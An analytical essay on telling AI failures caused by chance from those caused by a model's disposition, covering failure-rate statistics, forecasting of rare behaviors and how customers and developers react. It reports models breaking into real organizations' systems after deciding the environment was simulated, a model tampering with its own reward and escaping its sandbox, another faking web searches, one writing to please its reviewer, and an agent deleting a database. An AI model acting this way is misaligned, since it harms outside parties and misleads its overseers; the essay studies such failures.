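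Google's response to a message from its chatbot Gemini shows how little the first kind of chance explains. In November 2024, a graduate student in Michigan was asking Gemini about the challenges facing aging adults when it called him "a burden on society" and ended with "Please die. Please." Google said the message was an example of the "non-sensical responses" that language models can sometimes give, according to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*. The student's sister replied that the message had seemed directed at the reader and could have pushed someone vulnerable towards self-harm.

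The message was coherent abuse, even though it made no sense as an answer to a homework question. Google also gave no rate beyond "sometimes", which is true of every language model. That leaves open whether Gemini would do this once in a thousand such conversations or once in a billion, and whether competing chatbots would do it less often. Rerunning the conversation several thousand times, with Gemini and with other models, could have narrowed that down. If all of them had produced such abuse equally rarely, it would have been reasonable to treat the message as a rare failure common to language models.

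### A rare trigger and a strong disposition

A failure that is rare overall can be common in the situation that triggers it. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. When the company later reconstructed the triggering situation, Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in about 80% of runs.

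Both figures can be right. If failures occur only when the trigger is present, then:

overall failure rate = share of runs containing the trigger × failure rate when the trigger is present

If the 80% applied to every model in the scan, the trigger would have been present in about one run in 19,000. This is only an illustration, because the two figures are not strictly comparable. The 141,006 runs came from several models. Of the six harmful runs, four involved Claude Opus 4.7, one Mythos 5 and one the research model, so one in 23,500 is not Mythos 5's own rate. The scan counted break-ins at real organizations, while the reconstruction also counted acts such as faking an identity in a simulated world.

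The 80% is probably too high as well, because the simulated opponent tried to draw out bad behavior, and Anthropic does not know how often impossible tasks or unclear permissions arise in ordinary use. But the two figures differ by a factor of almost 19,000. Even if the reconstruction overstated the rate tenfold, Mythos 5 would still do something severely harmful in 8% of such situations, which is too often to call a fluke.

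The four Opus 4.7 runs also suggest a trigger, because all four came from the same exercise and the model attacked the same company in each. If harmful runs occurred at random, four of the six would be unlikely to come from one exercise unless it made up a large share of all runs. A more useful rate would be the share of that exercise's runs in which the model attacked the company.

Mythos 5's training shows a milder version of the same pattern. The model excused bad behavior as simulated in only about one in 4,000 episodes overall, but those episodes were concentrated in certain computer and website tasks, some of which had no working solution. In those tasks, the rate was about one in 150 early in training and one in 700 late. Those rates matter more than the overall one to a customer who wants an agent to operate websites.

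### What a search can miss

The organizations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the break-ins, so nobody would have counted them without Anthropic's first scan. That scan still missed an incident from January, which the company found in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A filter flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others that were as severe or worse.

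Those four incidents comprised seven runs in 481 million, or about one in 69 million. That rate is roughly 3,000 times lower than the July figure, although no model had changed. Most of the added transcripts probably had little to do with the situation that caused the failures. Anyone who quotes a very low failure rate should say which runs it covers, because adding harmless runs can make almost any failure look like a fluke.

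The result is reassuring about large, obvious break-ins, but less so than the size of the search suggests. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still have had about a 6% chance of finding all four known ones, and Anthropic knew about these four when it designed the search. The filter could miss harm that left no sign of internet access. Claude could also have accepted an explanation in a transcript that everything was simulated, as one of Anthropic's monitors did with the Mythos 5 transcript.

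The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that almost no other developer could run a search on this scale. A company that says it has never seen such a failure may be unable to search for one, so its statement is weak evidence that the failure is rare.

### Repeating the run

An investigator who wants to test the claim of a fluke should first repeat the run without changing anything: the same model version, settings, instructions, files and tools. Each repeat should start from a clean copy, so that nothing left over from one run affects the next. The number of failures then gives a range of plausible rates. These are 95% intervals, calculated by Wilson's method:

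| Failures in the repeats | Failure rates consistent with the result |
|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 16% |
| 3 of 20 | 5% to 36% |
| 0 of 150 | 0% to 2.5% |
| 3 of 150 | 0.7% to 5.7% |

Three failures in 20 repeats are enough to reject the claim that the original failure was a fluke. If the true rate were 1%, three or more failures would occur in only about one in a thousand sets of 20 repeats. Seeing no failures in 20 is much weaker evidence, because an agent that deletes the database in 2% of runs will get through 20 repeats without doing so about two times in three. The investigator would need about 150 repeats to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one deletion.

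Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured how much a short test can miss. They gave two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark, first five times each and then 150 times each. Qwen's overall rate of unsafe answers rose only from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts that produced at least one unsafe answer doubled. Of the prompts with no failures in the first five tries, 16.0% for Qwen and 3.8% for Gemma failed at least once in the longer test.

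Those shares may be too high, because the automated grader agreed with a human on only 80% of the 200 answers used to check it. A prompt tried 150 times counts as failing even if the grader wrongly marks just one answer as a failure. Still, the experiment shows why an accurate average isn't enough to determine what happened in one particular situation. Five tries per prompt were enough to estimate Qwen's overall rate, but far too few to find the prompts on which it sometimes failed.

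The next step is to vary the suspected trigger. If the retailer's agent failed after an unexpected error, the investigator can remove the error, replace it with a different one, or reword the request, then run each version many times. Even if the agent doesn't fail when the exact incident is repeated, it may still fail in similar situations. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary rewordings of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

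Similar situations are also a good place to look for more failures. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program on the results of the five-try test to predict which of the apparently safe prompts would fail later. The 10% it ranked as riskiest contained 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7% of Gemma's. Choosing prompts that resembled known failures worked almost as well. The retailer could likewise test other clean-up tasks with unclear file names before tasks chosen at random.

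Repeated runs can also support the claim that a failure was a fluke. If several hundred runs produce no deletions with the retailer's model or competing models, even when the trigger is varied, the retailer has little reason to switch. The original failure may still have come from the model sampling very unlikely words, but that risk would be too small for the retailer to measure, and other models may well carry it too.

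### One striking case picked from millions

People usually investigate an incident because it was alarming, not at random, and that can make it look more or less typical than it was.

Suppose a model carries out a million different tasks, once each. It has a 50% chance of failing on each of ten tasks and a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each of the others. On average, five failures will come from those ten tasks and one from all the rest combined. A screenshot of a failure doesn't show which kind of task it came from, but running the task 20 more times almost certainly will. The model has only about a one-in-a-million chance of completing one of the ten unreliable tasks 20 times in a row, but it would almost always do so with any other task.

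The original failure should not count as one of the repeats. The investigator chose this run because it had failed, so adding it to 20 clean repeats and reporting one failure in 21, or about 5%, would exaggerate the rate. A company understates the rate when it divides one known failure by all the conversations its model has had. That figure leaves out failures nobody reported, and it mixes situations that contained the trigger with the far greater number that didn't.

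A bizarre message does not necessarily have a special cause. Language models answer billions of queries a day, so a one-in-a-billion response can be expected every day. A single case among that many conversations is consistent with a very weak disposition to produce such messages. Investigators can avoid the problem by sampling runs at random from similar situations, whether or not anything went wrong in them.

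### When the good outcome was the fluke

Chance can also make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack in the original run, but backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of the restarts.

How long the model would have continued depends on how closely its decisions were linked. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every further stretch of ten actions, it would have had an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If a model that continued once would nearly always continue again, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

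Whether the model backed away depended on the evidence it saw as well as on luck. It never backed away when Anthropic replaced the real company's name with a fictional one, and it always did when Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the company was real. The real name therefore made it possible for the model to back away, but the model usually needed a much stronger hint.

The mistake that preceded the attack was more typical. The model had spent a long time deciding whether the internet was real and had wrongly concluded that it was a replica. When Anthropic replayed that stage, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time. The replays suggest that the mistake was normal for this model and the recovery was unusual, though a reader of the original transcript might have seen only an unfortunate mistake and a sensible recovery.

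### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A developer would do better to estimate a rare failure's probability before release than to argue about it afterwards. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), describes a way to do this with far fewer test queries than the model will receive in use. For each query, they estimate the *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior. This measures the model's disposition to produce that behavior when given that query.

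Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, suggests how those highest values should grow as the number of queries increases. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*). If *ψ*(*n*) is the score that only one query in *n* exceeds, then for large *n* it should follow a straight line:

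−log *n* = *aψ*(*n*) + *b*

The forecast comes from fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extending it. Suppose one query in 100 has more than a one-in-a-million chance of producing the failure, and one in 1,000 has more than a one-in-10,000 chance. Extending the line then gives a chance of about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. A developer who had tested 1,000 queries once each would probably have seen no failures, but could still predict that some users would send a query that fails about once in 60 tries.

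Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. But the method's average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large.

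The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same population as the later ones. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and also had no permitted solution. If no test contains anything like the trigger, the method has no relevant data to extrapolate from.

### Newer ways to measure rare behavior

Angell and colleagues reduce the computation needed to measure the failure rate of a single prompt. Testing each prompt only once can miss many failures. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of a set of dangerous requests when they answered once with their most likely words, but over 10,000 random tries per request, they gave at least one harmful answer to 74% and 64% of the requests, respectively.

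To avoid so many tries, the team uses importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample answers from the altered model, and correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. 500 samples are then enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders can use it only on models they can download. The team demonstrated it on single answers from small models, a much simpler case than an agent working over hundreds of steps.

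In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behavior using only a model's answers. They run random prompts, keep those that produced the worst behavior, search for similar prompts that do at least as badly, and repeat. If each of three rounds keeps the worst tenth, and a fifth of the final group crosses the danger threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000. They tested for extremely long or repetitive answers, not for harmful actions, and used a mathematical formula to generate the prompts. They stress that the result depends on both the model and the set of prompts, and does not estimate how often users will see the behavior.

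OpenAI has tried to forecast how often a new model will misbehave in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. Their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior were mostly within two to five times the rates they later measured in use. For GPT-5.4, the method was no better overall than assuming that the rates had not changed since the previous model, but it did better for most of the behaviors whose rates had changed substantially.

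The team's worst miss was its prediction that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator, while acting as if it had searched, in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations. The true figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error seems to have come from differences between the simulation's software and the real product's, so even slightly inaccurate test software can make a failure look like a fluke. A simulation can also be too small to reveal a rare failure. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

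All these methods start with a kind of failure that somebody has thought to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, November 2026) addresses failures that nobody has seen yet. It builds on a problem that the statistician I. J. Good studied in 1953, which was how to estimate the chance that the next animal you catch belongs to a new species. The classic estimate is the number of species caught exactly once divided by the total number of animals caught. If 1,000 test sessions have revealed 40 kinds of failure that each occurred once, the chance that the next session reveals a new kind is about 4%.

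A developer who keeps checking this estimate and stops testing when it looks good may stop on a lucky streak. Li and colleagues prevent this with an imaginary gambler who bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some level *u*. In the simplest version, the gambler's money is multiplied by 1 + *u* after every session that reveals nothing new and by *u* after every session that does. Once the gambler has 20 times the starting stake, the developer can be 95% confident that the chance is below *u*, no matter when it stops testing. For *u* = 1%, this takes 302 sessions in a row with nothing new, almost exactly what the rule of three gives. The full method combines many bets of different sizes and starting times, so that the gambler can recover from early discoveries.

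Li and colleagues tested this method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which they had identified 538 kinds of failure. They needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new kind was below 10%. A developer would need roughly 70,000 sessions in a row with nothing new, even with the simplest bet, to show that the chance is below one in 23,500, the rate in Anthropic's first scan. The method also doesn't account for how bad a failure is, so an unseen failure that misnames a file counts the same as one that deletes a customer database.

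## What customers, investors and developers do after a failure

Even a correct attribution puts no pressure on a model unless someone buys, invests or trains differently because of it. Commercial aviation is a useful benchmark because crashes are public, official investigators publish their causes, and passengers can often choose another airline.

### Share prices after airline crashes

Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, ran an event study of airline crashes, comparing each airline's share return around the crash with the return that movements in the wider market would have predicted. They separated crashes that were the airline's fault, such as those caused by pilot error, from crashes that were not. Airlines at fault lost a statistically significant part of their market value, and the others did not. Mitchell and Maloney attributed part of the loss to higher insurance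 premiums and the rest to lost reputation. Official investigations often take a year or more, so investors must have judged fault from early reports, and on average they judged it well.

The penalty may still be too small. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) estimated in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* that a fatal accident cost an airline's shareholders about 1% of the company's value, which is probably less than it cost society. They found little sign that passengers avoided the airline before US deregulation, and only weak signs afterwards. So *a* can be close to 1 while *L*, the business lost per charged failure, remains too low to justify spending much on prevention.

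A crash also does some damage to airlines that had nothing to do with it. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, looked at rivals' share prices and how much their routes overlapped with those of the airline that crashed. They concluded that some passengers switch to a rival, which rewards a safer airline, but others fly less, which rewards no airline for being safer.

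### Forgiving the brand and blaming the technology

Experiments suggest that consumers blame a company less for an algorithm's mistake than for a human one, and that they blame the technology more broadly. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) reports eight experiments in which people learned that a brand had caused harm. They judged the brand less harshly when the error was an algorithm's rather than a person's, because they saw the algorithm as having less of a mind and therefore less responsibility. This leniency shrank if the algorithm seemed human, used machine learning, did a subjective task or intervened directly in what happened. An AI agent with a human-sounding name that runs commands on its own has at least three of those features, so a company that deploys one should expect less forgiveness than a bank that used the wrong interest formula.

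The journal's press release, *When Algorithms Go Bad* (Weingarden, 2021), presents the findings as guidance for managers. A retailer that reads them has a reason to tell customers that "the algorithm did it". A company that sells the algorithm has the opposite incentive, which may partly explain why Amazon, the maker of Kiro, preferred to blame "user error".

People also generalize from one failed system to others. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants in total. In the first study, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly home care had fallen from 56 hours to 32. Half read that an algorithm had reduced her hours, and half that a person had. They rated from 1 to 7 how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make such errors in Kentucky. The average rating was 5.32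 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. A similar gap appeared in a representative sample of Americans (4.81 against 4.30) and among people who worked or had trained in technology (5.30 against 4.78).

People seem to generalize more from an algorithm's failure than from a human official's because they think algorithms are much alike. In a study of 502 people, participants rated the similarity of algorithms at 5.60 and of human officials at 4.46, and this difference statistically accounted for most of the extra generalization. Participants who scored high on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms generalized as much as those who scored low.

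Telling people that the systems differed did help. When Longoni and colleagues also told participants that states used different contractors, whose algorithms had little in common, the rating for the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, which was statistically indistinguishable from the rating for a person. One short paragraph was enough, but it was unusually blunt, and participants read it immediately before answering.

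A promise of human oversight had an even larger effect. Participants rated the second algorithm 4.30 if it would only assist a person who made the final decision, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm deciding alone. They did not know whether the person would be good at catching errors. Grigorev was overseeing his agent when he approved the command that deleted his database, so the reassurance may often be undeserved.

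Giving an AI a name may not stop its misconduct from worsening attitudes to other AIs either. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) described immoral acts by an AI or a human assistant and measured attitudes to that assistant and to its whole group. In the first experiment, with 720 people, one chatbot's misconduct worsened attitudes to chatbots generally, and a human assistant's misconduct had about the same effect on attitudes to human assistants. When the second experiment, with 684 people, gave the wrongdoer a name, the effect on attitudes to other AIs remained but the effect on attitudes to other humans disappeared.

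None of these experiments let people choose between two AI products, and Longoni and colleagues had no comparison group that read about no failure, so the ratings can't be used to calculate what share of the blame spreads. There is better evidence that people abandon a system after seeing it fail firsthand. Longoni and colleagues review earlier research in which people who saw an adviser make a mistake relied on it less afterward, and the drop was larger for an algorithm than for a human unless the algorithm could learn. A developer that promises to fix the fault in the next version may benefit from that exception.

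### Why shared blame does not help the safer model

Suppose a fraction *s* of each charge falls on all models equally, because customers conclude something about "AI", and the rest falls on the model that failed. The fitness equation from the earlier analysis becomes:

*w* = *w*₀ − *aL*[(1 − *s*)*d* + *s* × mean *d*]

The second term in the brackets is the same for every model, so it cannot change their relative success. In the Price equation, the pressure on the average failure rate shrinks by the factor 1 − *s*. The table uses the same two models as before, which start with equal market shares and cause 1 and 3 failures per million uses. Customers blame every failure on AI of some kind, and each time they do, use falls by 100,000.

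| Share of blame that spreads (*s*) | Business the careful model keeps | Business the riskier model keeps | Careful model's new share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 70% | 56% |
| Half | 85% | 75% | 53% |
| All | 80% | 80% | 50% |

The two developers together lose a fifth of their business in every row. Customers in the last row are just as upset about the failures as those in the first, but their reaction gives nobody a reason to prefer the careful model.

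A large developer would still have some reason to prevent failures, since it suffers from the industry's bad reputation too. If all blame spreads across the industry by market share, a developer with half the market saves half as much from each failure it prevents as it would if it took all the blame itself, and one with 2% of the market saves 2% as much. A newcomer has the weakest incentive, even if its model is the safest, because its market share is the smallest. Rivals also benefit from any developer's improvement, so the developer gains no advantage over them. Tirole described this problem of collective reputation.

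Customers are sometimes right to treat one developer's failure as evidence about another developer's model. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional company in an exercise. Axios noted that this closely resembled the Claude Opus 4.7 case at Anthropic. The testing firm Irregular was involved in both. When two developers' models make the same mistake in the same kind of exercise, the likely causes are the exercise and a tendency that the models share. These two incidents alone therefore give a buyer no reason to switch from one model to the other.

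### After the disclosures of summer 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. Customers and investors could therefore see when each company made its announcement and, in several cases, which models were involved. AISI also gave a count for each model. Of the 19 unsanctioned actions it first reported, Axios attributed 17 to Claude Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

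Customers also had reasons not to react. Anthropic said that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behavior, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*. An OpenAI spokesperson said the conditions in its own case "do not reflect ordinary use". A customer who believed these statements could reasonably have stayed, so if few customers left, that would be weak evidence that they don't care which model is at fault.

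Anthropic later tested its safeguards and found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its public models, would have stopped the three main incidents. The software that blocks dangerous commands when Claude Code works without asking permission would have stopped two of them. These results are relevant to someone worried about hacking, but less reassuring for the retailer, whose agent deleted a database with a valid key and an ordinary command.

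The early reports also included an explanation that Anthropic withdrew six weeks later. Axios wrote that the open internet connection had caused the models to treat real systems as part of the exercise. It then corrected its story to say that, according to Anthropic, the models had not "escaped". The correction was right about the connection, but it drew more attention to the set-up. Anyone who relied on the early reports about Mythos 5 would have blamed the model too little, whereas airline investors seem to have identified fault quite well from early reports.

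Disclosures of this kind might even attract business. The full headline of Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* includes the question "Real worry or marketing?" The suspicion is understandable, because a model that can break into real companies is evidently capable, and some buyers want capability more than restraint. In the Price equation, their business would add to *G*, the extra business that comes with a harmful disposition. However, the incidents were rather poor advertising because, according to Axios, Claude used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords.

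It would be hard to do an event study like the one on airlines. Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in July. By late October it had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to sell some (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*), but a price set months later would also reflect everything else that had happened since July. Shares in Meta and Google's parent company trade daily, but both companies earn most of their money from advertising, so even a serious setback for their models might barely move the price.

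A single event also gives very little statistical power. If a share price normally moves by about 2% a day, one announcement would have to move it by around 4% to stand out. Detecting an average effect of 1% would take at least 16 independent events. There were fewer disclosures than that over the summer, and they were not independent, because one company's announcement prompted another's search and investors may have expected the later ones.

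Revenue figures can't answer the question either. Suppose a developer's revenue would have grown by 40% in a quarter, but a disclosure drives away customers worth 2% of the total. Revenue then grows by 37%, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the missing three points came from the disclosure, a price cut, a shortage of computing power or a rival's new model. Annual contracts also delay departures. Company totals hide customers who switch between a developer's models, and those switches matter most if Mythos 5 was worse than its successors. If several developers disclose similar incidents at about the same time, comparing their growth does not isolate the effect of any one disclosure.

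The evidence on individual customers is only anecdotal. Grigorev kept using his agent, and the founder of PocketOS remained enthusiastic about AI after losing his live database. Both wrote publicly about what happened, so they may be unusual. To learn what customers generally do, a researcher would need account-level usage records from before and after a failure, and a comparison group that used the same model without an incident. Surveys asking companies why they switched would help less, because a company that blamed its own permissions would have no reason to mention the model.

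### What developers correct on their own

Weak pressure from customers may not matter much if developers fix their models anyway. Developers hold the logs, can rerun the model and change its training, and may find a fault before it harms any customer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives several examples.

In February 2026, Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. Staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. They took this as a sign that it was learning to please whoever scored it, and discarded three days of training. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. It flagged over 10% of the tasks for problems such as being broken or rewarding cheating, and put them back only after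 fixing them. Both corrections came months before the July disclosures.

To test whether faulty tasks matter, Anthropic also trained a model on 80 real tasks that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, the model broke out of its restricted environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment shows that training concentrated on such tasks can give a model a dangerous disposition. It doesn't establish that the much smaller number left in ordinary training caused the July incidents, and Anthropic says only that those tasks were probably a partial cause.

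In Anthropic's simulated exercises, the newer models Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 caused severe harm much less often than Mythos 5. Customers had little to do with this improvement. Anthropic also corrected its July diagnosis, although public criticism and the prospect of an investigation by METR may have encouraged the correction.

However, developers don't always read the logs they hold. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, and it admits that its efforts had missed especially the tests run by outside partners. It began the July search because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident, and OpenAI had made the connection only after Hugging Face published an account of the break-in. So outside events started the correction, though none of them was a customer leaving. A developer whose model people download and run themselves would not normally have the logs.

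Misattribution also happens inside companies. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged some training tasks as faulty, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. These reviewers determine which problems the developer corrects, much as customers determine which failures lose it business.

Commercial pressure affects corrections too. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. Its release of the more usable version of Mythos 5 was a similar compromise. Such choices are easier when nobody expects customers to leave over the resulting risk.

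The falling rates are also weaker evidence of improvement than they appear. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. This might mean that they would behave better in a real system, or that they still find reasons to continue, as Mythos 5 did. AISI's results for GPT-6 Astra also showed that improvement is not general across developers.

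### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

If developers reliably corrected their own models, an independent reviewer should find their internal evidence convincing. METR's October 2026 review is a partial test of this, covering the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on misaligned models in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had rated that danger "very low" in February. In August it raised the rating to "low" because of the hacking incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The change suggests that Anthropic attributed the incidents at least partly to its models, since it would have had no reason to revise its opinion of them if it had blamed the incidents entirely on other causes.

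Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the misalignment it knows about will probably do little harm, and that undetected severe misalignment across all contexts is very unlikely. It also rates as low the expected harm from severe misalignment that depends on context, which this report calls a dangerous disposition with a narrow trigger. Anthropic acknowledges that such misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

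Jurkovic and colleagues at METR agreed that the overall risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This matters for the argument about self-correction because a model that can't yet do catastrophic harm is safe for now whether or not its developer has found its faults, and that protection weakens as models improve.

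They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Anthropic's findings support the second criticism. In September, it acknowledged that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment as severe as that in the summer's incidents. It has since added tests that imitate those incidents, including an exercise with no permitted solution, but says other gaps probably remain. A developer can train against a known trigger much more easily than against one it has never tested.

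The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A customer who read only the public version would have overestimated how well Anthropic could see its own failures. This is a problem for the argument that developers don't need the market, because customers would have to trust a process whose weak points they are not shown.

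METR's staff did not test the models, interview employees or search the logs for the review, so they could judge whether Anthropic had made its case but not whether the newer models were safer. A stricter standard would also count against every developer, since nobody has a method for confidently ruling out rare misalignment. Even so, the review gives little support to the idea that internal correction can replace outside pressure, even at a developer that publishes unusually detailed material about its failures.

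### Whether candor pays

A developer that publishes an unfavorable diagnosis raises its own attribution rate, and it can lose business to a rival that stays silent, even if the rival's models are no safer. Suppose two developers have each had ten serious incidents. One searches thoroughly and finds and publishes eight, while the other searches casually and finds and publishes one. Buyers who count published incidents will think the first developer's models are eight times as dangerous.

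Sophisticated buyers might instead assume the worst about a company that discloses nothing. That would reward candor, but only if buyers know that the silent company has looked for failures. Otherwise they can't tell whether it is hiding failures, hasn't looked for them or has none. If the public blames AI in general for a disclosed failure, the silent rival is harmed too, which perversely reduces the candid company's disadvantage.

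The reaction to Anthropic is mixed and comes mostly from commentators. Mowshowitz reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. One is about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that some of the actions on Calvin's list were mistakes, and Mowshowitz counts the letter among those Amodei agreed the company could have handled better.

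Calvin's list does not include the September assessment, in which Anthropic blamed its models. At least for this critic, the favorable explanation damaged the company's reputation more than the unfavorable one. But the letter drew criticism partly because Anthropic had since published the evidence against it. If the company had stopped at its July diagnosis, outsiders would have found the letter much harder to dispute.

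Candor also disrupted Anthropic's work, regardless of how anyone outside the company reacted. After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training. A company that had blamed only a faulty connection could have repaired it and continued. Amodei argues that Anthropic has taken many safety measures that cost it business, and Mowshowitz accepts that several did. If so, its disclosures show that a developer may publish bad news despite the incentives, but they don't show that the market rewards it for doing so.
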